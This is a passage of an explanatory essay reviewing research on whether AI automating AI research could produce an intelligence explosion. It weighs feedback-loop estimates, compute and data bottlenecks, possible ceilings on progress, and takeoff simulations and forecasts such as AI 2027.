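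The slope of 6.5 has a different weakness. It measures how extra compute affects a model, so it applies to better algorithms only if compute and better algorithms are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest they are not, because many algorithmic advances have helped large models much more than small ones.

But the 9% is by far the weakest number. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and consider the fourfold uplift "very likely to be an overestimate". Anthropic staff gave the fourfold figure when the company was introducing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. The uplift also applies only to the work people do, and research needs experiments too. If engineers write code four times as fast but wait just as long for results, the research as a whole speeds up by much less.

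### Why the loop is probably getting stronger

An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point changed along the way. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, and observe that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A language model that can't write working code adds nothing to research, even if it is much better than the one before.

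The strength of the loop depends heavily on when the uplift came. If research had gained nothing from the first eight points and the full fourfold uplift from the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point. The loop would have a strength of 1.13, above the threshold, although its average over the whole period would still be 0.56. Nobody has published the data needed to tell whether this happened.

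The loop also has reason to strengthen as companies hand more research to AI, because the same improvement in the models then adds more to total research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate how much it adds, which starts from what companies spend on running AI researchers. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more computing imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much that adds to total research depends on how large a part AI researchers play, which their share of research spending approximates. One point adds only 1.5% to 3% if they account for a tenth of spending, but 7.5% to 15% if they account for half, and the top of that range is the threshold.

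Other changes could weaken the feedback loop. AI is likely to speed up some parts of model-building much more than others. If two steps each use half the compute needed for training, and AI removes almost all the compute needed for one of them, overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further gains in that step add almost nothing. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If the code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, AI can improve it by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts because of such effects.

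### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually enthusiastic about new technology, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak, whereas a strength of 0.56 implies that it is only 1.8 times too weak. Naam refers to the same model, so the disagreement is about its inputs.

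With returns to research at 1 and the slope at 6.5, a shortfall of 5 to 10 means that each ECI point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort, rather than 9%. The spending method gives the same range if a tenth of research spending goes to running AI researchers. Correcting the fourfold uplift gives a similar result. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If making people four times as productive affects only that third, total research effort rises 1.6-fold, or 2.9% per point, and the loop is about 5 times too weak. If people are only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the loop is nearly 11 times too weak.

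Naam's range is therefore quite plausible as an average for 2025 and early 2026, and probably more realistic than 0.56. It is less useful as a guide to the near future, because AI's role in research has been growing very quickly. On the spending method, a fivefold increase from a tenth could reach the threshold.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's broader case. Naam argues that OpenAI's data suggest AI can automate only short pieces of research. He also argues that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed research up by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Finally, he sees no sign yet that progress is accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before,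 but they find that progress has sped up.

Rising costs per unit of progress reveal little about the strength of the feedback loop, because the apparent returns depend on the choice of axes. Suppose research spending and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. The ECI rises by the same 7 points each year, while the cost of a point triples. A chart of points against dollars seems to show severely diminishing returns. But a chart of efficiency against spending, with both axes logarithmic, shows a straight line with a slope of 1, which is the threshold. If the slope were 2, well above the threshold, the ECI would rise by 14 points a year and the cost of a point would still triple annually.

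The lack of visible acceleration is better evidence, but it is now disputed. Epoch's index has risen in a fairly straight line since 2024, while METR estimates that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before. Garicano and Imas are likely right that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, but ideas also got harder to find in computer chips, where returns were about 5.

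In the essay that Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenges the assumption that the loop will strengthen gradually. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. In both fields, progress often comes from persistence and combining ideas from neighbouring areas, and developers can check the answers and let AI practise thousands of times. If AI research follows the same path, measurements of how little AI contributed last year would give almost no warning of a sudden increase.

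The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. A computer can check whether a change makes a small model train faster, much as it can check a proof. But finding out whether the change still helps in a model a thousand times larger takes an expensive experiment, and finding out whether a research direction is worth a year's effort may take a year. Patel's argument is a good reason to expect sudden gains in parts of AI research, but not in all of it at once.

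Naam argues against a runaway explosion, but he still expects AI to advance incredibly quickly compared with almost any other technology. He concedes that he could be wrong.

### Better AI researchers and cheaper ones

All these calculations treat AI's contribution as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. The standard equation implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

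Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) from efficiency (its output per unit of compute on those tasks). The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The next table applies the model's formula to a company whose human researchers alone would produce 1 unit of research. Each row shows a different ratio of AI labour to human labour.

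| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human labour | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people can't keep up with the other half. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, going from 90% to 99% of tasks adds nothing, because the company has no spare AI labour to put on the extra tasks. Large gains require increases in both the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do, and in the long run the slower of the two determines how fast output grows.

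With fixed compute and staff, an intelligence explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the research output the company could reach with unlimited AI labour. The tasks that only people can do limit that output. At an elasticity of 0.61, halving the share of these tasks raises the limit almost sixfold.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months, to estimate how fast capability is growing. He combines them with data on how long research tasks take people, and assumes that the number of tasks falls as a power law as they get longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon removes the same proportion of the tasks that AI can't yet do. He bases his figures for efficiency on published estimates of algorithmic progress.

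| Returns | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only just above. In simulations that varied all the inputs within their margins of error, an explosion occurred in 49% of runs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs.

Tadepalli's 49% is the chance that growth would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over tasks and getting more efficient at the rates of the past few years, not the chance that an explosion is beginning now. It is consistent with a loop strength well below 1, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is enough, and a loop that is too weak today could meet Tadepalli's conditions later. The 49% also assumes that the model is correct, but the model leaves out shortages of compute for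 training and experiments, and including them could only lower the figure. The capability estimate may also be too high, since time horizons are measured on tasks that a computer can check, and Naam found far shorter time horizons in real work at OpenAI and Google.

### Measurements that would settle it

According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning every other input. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth had an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

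Falling prices give only a rough indication of the returns to AI research. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports Epoch's finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year for three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for 0.04 cents a question. If all of the 13-fold fall came from better software and research effort tripled each year, returns would be 2.3. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, and the cost of using AI for research does not necessarily fall as fast as the cost of answering exam questions.

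AI companies could provide much better evidence without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which outsiders now have to guess. They also want to know how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending method depends entirely on the last of these, but there is almost no public data on it.

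Neither figure would directly show how much research a better model adds, which METR's note calls the most uncertain relationship. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring it with a randomised trial. A company could give some of its research teams its newest model and others an older one, keep their compute the same, and compare how much progress they make. For two models one ECI point apart, the threshold is a 15% difference in progress, which would be hard to detect because research is so erratic. For models five points apart, it is a little more than a doubling, which a modest trial could detect or rule out.

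Companies could also vary each team's staff and compute to measure how far one can replace the other. This is expensive with human staff, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but from people who make such decisions every week. Companies would need to repeat any of these measurements with each new generation of models, because the strength of the loop in 2025 may be a poor guide to its strength at the end of 2026.

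## Could shortages of computing power, data or time stop the acceleration?

AI can supply huge amounts of research labour, but research also needs chips to run experiments, data to train models, and time for experiments and training runs to finish. Whether a shortage of one of these would stop an acceleration depends on how far extra labour can make up for it.

### Researchers and experiments

Suppose research output, F, depends equally on labour, L, and experiments, E, and both start at 1. Economists often write this as

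F = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1. Raising labour a thousandfold while experiments stay fixed gives 1/(½ × 0.001 + ½ × 1), which is just under 2. The table shows how much the result depends on σ.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
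| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| No limit | 2 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is below 1, the fixed number of experiments limits research output, but the limit can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers σ = 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would then take 12 days, so an intelligence explosion would happen before the acceleration ended.

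At σ = 1 output has no ceiling, but labour counts only in proportion to its weight. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves labour a weight of one-third. A thousandfold increase in labour then raises output tenfold, instead of the 32-fold it would at a weight of one-half. Returns to research fall to a third of their previous value, so the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

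The same dilution affects today's speed-ups. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%, partly because research needs experiments as well as labour. With a weight of one-third, the formula gives 17%.

### Two estimates that disagree

Nobody knows the value of σ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer it from what companies buy. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace staff with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The study's 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024.

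Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute very easily. They then counted experiments instead, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

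The results differ because compute got cheaper while full-size experiments got more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold and the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute throughout the period. If raw compute is what matters, they were shifting their spending to it as it got cheaper, which is what we'd expect if compute can replace staff. But if full-size experiments are what matter, companies were spending more on them even as they got more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without them.

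Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for OpenAI's spending in 2024, which was a third as much on research compute as on training. They applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

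The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems to, because with equal weights, unlimited labour would still raise output more than 300-fold at a σ of 0.89.

Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that the best next step is to run experiments on research itself. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill admit that these experiments wouldn't settle everything, since only a few companies can afford tests at the largest scale.

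### Can better researchers manage with fewer experiments?

Those who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers get more from each experiment, because they choose more informative tests, catch mistakes before using any chips, and learn more from small models. If a test using a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full-size test.

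Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model. A one-off improvement in extrapolating from small tests raises output but doesn't change the condition for acceleration. That condition changes only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating as it gets better at everything else. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. They add that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works as the largest models keep growing.

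History gives the proponents some support. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while companies have added staff more slowly. If raw compute and labour had to stay in nearly fixed proportions, such a large shift should have caused a severe shortage of researchers by now. The evidence is weaker for full-size experiments, because the largest training runs grew along with the available compute.

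### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can also mislead, because some algorithms help large models far more than small ones. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Including published estimates for other improvements, such as better datasets, brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

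Much of the missing gain appeared when the researchers changed the size of the models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of typical notable models in 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. The product of the three factors is about 3,400.

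On this account, much of developers' algorithmic progress comes from running a few good ideas on more and more compute. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. Automated researchers might also miss an advance like the transformer, because its advantage would barely show in a small test. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem for AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

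However, the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the study had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and a small error in the measured trend would change the result a lot. The study also stops in 2023, before developers introduced reasoning models.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the effect is real but expects it to be small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. To predict what would happen with fixed compute, it should instead test its 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that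 result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

The bias is small here because compute only tripled between the two models. Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the bias even smaller. But correcting for it in his example still reduces the estimated returns to research by about a quarter, which is enough to lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9 and take it below the threshold.

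Anthropic's recent models suggest that the size of training runs is not currently limiting progress. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company with a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do that many in under three days. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. A reply there points out that the strongest models may still have used more.

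This is good evidence against the view that each better model needs a much larger training run. It doesn't show that AI research could do without more compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for such research. If final training runs use only a small share of a company's chips, the rest can run experiments, and Anthropic may have found its better algorithms by running many of them. Kaplan's figures don't refute Gundlach and colleagues either. A run of just under 10²⁶ operations is still thousands of times larger than the 2023 runs in their calculation, so it is easily large enough to benefit from algorithms that work best at scale.

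### Chips and data

The supply of chips is growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold.

This kind of slowdown would hold research back but not stop it. Suppose experiments have a weight of two-thirds in research, staff numbers grow 2.5-fold a year and returns to research are 1. Efficiency then doubles every 7.6 months if compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for chips as a whole, and every 9.1 months if it grows only 2.5-fold. AI labour would have to make up that difference before progress could accelerate.

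AI developers may run short of training text before they run short of chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems more capable than themselves.

In mathematics and programming, developers get round a shortage of data by letting a model make its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. The method also suits parts of AI research, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the model learns faster. It works less well in biology, where feedback from the real world can be slow, expensive and unclear. AI research might therefore accelerate despite a shortage of data, while progress in other fields lags behind.

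Better algorithms can also extract more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past algorithmic progress worked this way, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill think the question is still open, and that a software-driven explosion would be less likely if most past gains came from better data.

A shortage of text has not visibly slowed training so far. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict text before post-training. The models' log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so similar progress isn't guaranteed in fields where data are scarce.

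### The time needed to retrain

Even with plenty of chips and data, a company has to wait for its training runs and experiments to finish. Forethought argues that progress could still accelerate, because companies could keep shortening both with better algorithms, which have made them more efficient in the past.

AI companies can split each efficiency gain between shorter training runs and stronger models. Suppose each new model brings a fourfold gain, and a company splits it evenly. Each run then takes half as long as the one before and achieves what would have taken twice the previous run's compute with the old methods. If the first run takes three months, ten runs take just under six months in total.

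The tenth run would take about four hours, so researchers would have to find, test and install another fourfold improvement in roughly that time. In this example, retraining slows the acceleration but stops it only if the research can't keep up or training times can't get any shorter.

### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect can end in a stall even while AI's own contribution is speeding up. If training needs two processes, their compute costs add up:

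1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ the efficiency of the process only people can improve, and A₂ the efficiency of the process AI can improve. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute, 99 of them for the process AI can improve, and AI's improvements get larger each round.

| Round | AI makes its process more efficient by | Compute for that process | Total compute | Overall gain |
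|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 99 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 66 | 67 | 1.5-fold |
| 2 | 2-fold | 33 | 34 | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | 3-fold | 11 | 12 | 2.8-fold |
| 4 | 5-fold | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8-fold |
| 5 | 10-fold | 0.22 | 1.22 | 2.6-fold |
| 6 | 20-fold | 0.011 | 1.011 | 1.2-fold |

Overall progress accelerates for four rounds. By the sixth, it has almost stopped, even though AI is improving one process faster than ever, because nearly all the remaining compute goes to the other process, which AI can't yet improve. In a real feedback loop, AI's improvements would then slow down too, since the models doing the research would no longer be getting much better. Progress would pick up again if AI learned to improve the other process.

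The spurt in the table makes training almost 100 times as efficient before it stalls. If each round took a month, most people would call that an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures (the basic designs of models), which take many resources to test. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer alone accounts for 72% of the progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the next large gains also require a new architecture, AI's smaller contribution to that work could seriously limit the acceleration.

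### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects obstacles like these to prevent an intelligence explosion. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that an explosion requires three things: models must be able to keep producing better models, each improvement must be bigger than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

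One obstacle to acceleration is that AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. A model with a better score isn't always more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge of good post-training is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, which developers must achieve without making the model worse at other things. Adding more agents also increases repeated and wasted work. Lambert therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

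Growth can accelerate even if some of each gain is lost, so the requirement that nothing be lost is too strict. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to a further 1.5% without friction. If friction wastes a fifth of that, 1.2% is left and growth still accelerates. In this example, friction stops the acceleration only if it wastes more than a third. Lambert's point about repeated work is stronger, because waste that grows with the number of agents could eventually exceed any such limit.

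The prediction of linear progress also depends on the scale, so it could be right for the Epoch Capabilities Index and wrong for algorithmic efficiency.

Others, including Dwarkesh Patel, have moved away from Lambert's position. In early 2026 Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He now thinks automated research will produce so much progress in one year that AI will equal the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind partly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

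In the same essay, Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress, so faster progress in 2026 doesn't refute the friction argument. AI agents would provide stronger evidence against it if they improved a full-size model in many respects at once, without people deciding which trade-offs to accept.

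## How far could AI improve before progress levels off?

Almost everyone who expects an intelligence explosion also expects it to end, but estimates of how high the limit is and how soon progress will reach it differ enormously. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicted that computing would keep accelerating throughout this century, but he thought the limits of matter and energy would start to constrain it within a couple of centuries. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, estimated that the trends behind such predictions could continue for only about another tenfold increase. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assumed that AI training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after AI takes over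 the research.

### The possible ceilings, from lowest to highest

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The lowest is set by the abilities of the AI that starts the process. If that AI can tune existing methods but not invent new ones, it will run out of things to tune. Two projects that start with different systems could therefore stall at different levels.

Training data may set the next limit. Much of what people know was never written down, such as how dough should feel or why a particular company works the way it does. An AI could be very intelligent and still lack this knowledge.

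The next limit is that of the present type of algorithm, since even the best possible neural network might do far less than some other design could with the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimated the room for improvement in algorithms and data together by comparison with the human brain. They put a person's lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations and guessed that the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10²⁸ to train. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, they estimated that matching the brain would make training 100 to a million times as efficient. They also listed ways to do better than the brain.

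| Improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 | 100,000 |
| Only relevant data | 3 | 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 | 300 |
| No biological constraints on the design | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best features of different brains | 3 | 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 | 10 |
| All together | 7,000 | 90 trillion |

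They thought the high total was an overestimate and probably counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10 billion. Multiplying by the gap between AI and the brain gives their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

These are guesses, as Davidson and Houlden say. The largest entry applies a rule for training language models to the brain, which has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, at one a second. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for brains. The biggest measured gain they cite is far smaller, a hundredfold improvement over three years in training a model like GPT-2.

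The current type of chip has limits too. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, when their features would be a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional circuits would take over. Physics allows much more than today's silicon achieves. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 1,000 watts uses over 300 million times that much energy per operation. The real gap is smaller, because one operation involves many bits.

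Energy sets another physical limit. Humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. The galaxy has 200 billion stars, but Ord points out that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow, growing at most with the cube of time. Even at the speed of light, doubling the volume within reach would take 26 years from a radius of 100 light years, and 260 years from a radius of 1,000.

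The highest ceiling on AI progress is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts it couldn't deduce, would lose some games from a bad enough starting position, and couldn't predict chaotic systems for long. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead takes measurements about a thousand times as precise. Ord warns that people often assume an intelligence explosion would reach this ceiling, and so imagine the resulting AI as all-knowing or perfectly rational. The explosion could stop far below the ceiling and still leave AI well beyond human ability.

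### Ord's four phases

Ord thinks generation times may reach their minimum before AI reaches any of these ceilings. Progress would then go through four phases. The table illustrates them with invented numbers, starting at A = 1 with a ceiling of a trillion.

| Phase | Years | Doubling time | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-paced exponential | 0–3 | 12 months | 8 |
| Super-exponential climb, as AI takes over the research | 3–5 | falls from 12 months to 1 | 3,700 |
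| Machine-paced exponential | 5–7 | 1 month | 58 billion |
| Plateau | from 7 | keeps lengthening | 996 billion by year 8 |

The machine-paced phase accounts for 24 of the 40 doublings. At the end of year 7, A is only 6% below a pure exponential, so the bend would be hard to see in noisy data, but a year later progress has almost stopped.

This sequence depends on generation times reaching their floor well before A nears its ceiling. If the ceiling were 3,000 instead of a trillion, A would level off during the climb, and there would be no period of exponential growth at a pace set by machines. The sequence also requires each round to produce the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but nobody has measured for fully automated research.

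### A simulation with a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company hands all its AI research to AI. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, all equally capable and thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The simulation has three main inputs, and the researchers drew random values for each:

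- **Initial speed-up:** how much faster software improves once AI takes over, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research (r):** from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the ceiling:** 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Compute and better software have together been worth about a factor of ten a year, so they count this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

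A less important input, p, measures how much faster research goes with more AI researchers working in parallel. Its median is 0.3, which means that doubling their number makes progress about 23% faster. After each doubling of software, the time the next one takes is multiplied by

2^(p(1/r − 1))

The ceiling enters through r, which falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

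As a result, the ceiling slows progress long before software gets near it. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1. By then, software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, where r₀ is the starting value of r. If r₀ is 1.2, that fraction is a sixth. With 11 orders of magnitude available, training then becomes about 70 times as efficient before progress starts to slow. If r₀ is 2.4, it becomes more than two million times as efficient before that point.

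Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes at least ten. (Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.) They put the chances of the same progress within four months at about 40% and 10%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace. They attribute half of that pace to growing compute, so software alone would need to make six years of progress at its own recent pace to produce three years of overall progress.

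Returns to research make the biggest difference. The next table uses their equations, with an initial speed-up of 8 and p set to 0.3, and shows how many years of progress would be made in the first year.

| Starting r | Ceiling 6 years away | 11 years away | 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 2.4 | 5.8 | 10 | 15 |

The height of the ceiling hardly matters at 0.6, because progress fades so early, but it largely determines the result at 2.4, because AI uses up most of the room for improvement within the year. With the other inputs at their central values, an initial speed-up of 2 gives about 1.3 years of progress in the best year, and a speed-up of 32 gives just under 7.

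Davidson and Houlden reached their central value of 1.2 for returns by making a series of rough adjustments to an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces smarter models, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main stage of training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines to try ideas on. They then lowered it to 1.2 because AI companies will have used up some of the easier ideas by 2030. The doubling was a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If they had multiplied by 1.7 instead of 2, the final value would have been about 1, the threshold for acceleration.

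Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers, but they think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as now and might be more than 10 times as fast. They think it would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. That conclusion depends on where they put the ceiling and on returns falling steadily as software approaches it. They admit that returns could instead collapse early or hold up until software is almost at its limit.

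### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies a 2025 scenario of the following few years, uses a different method. Its forecasters estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then how much AI would speed them up. They estimated that people would need a median of four years to get from an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best AI researchers, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. They also gave a 15% chance that the first AI would already match the best researchers. If AI made algorithmic progress five times as fast, the four years would shrink to about ten months. Like Davidson and Houlden, they assumed that training compute would not grow.

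Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of an even faster intelligence explosion, so AI 2027 is towards the fast end of their range.

The forecasters have since revised their model. AI Futures (2025) pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by about three to five years, largely because in the new model AI speeds up research less before that point. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved the forecast slightly earlier. The forecasters also began to simulate the training runs needed to put better software to use, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and a very fast one less likely.

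Davidson and Houlden found that retraining made almost no difference to their results. In their version, a company uses about one in six software doublings to shorten its training runs, so training keeps up with research. Simulating the training runs themselves is more realistic, but may still leave out other delays. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, allows for this by giving a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks stretch the takeoff to at least six months.

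The forecasters estimate that AI has so far advanced at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75% of that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, but it covers only the years before the predicted explosion, so it provides little evidence of how fast the explosion would be or where it would stop.

### Does a new method always take over?

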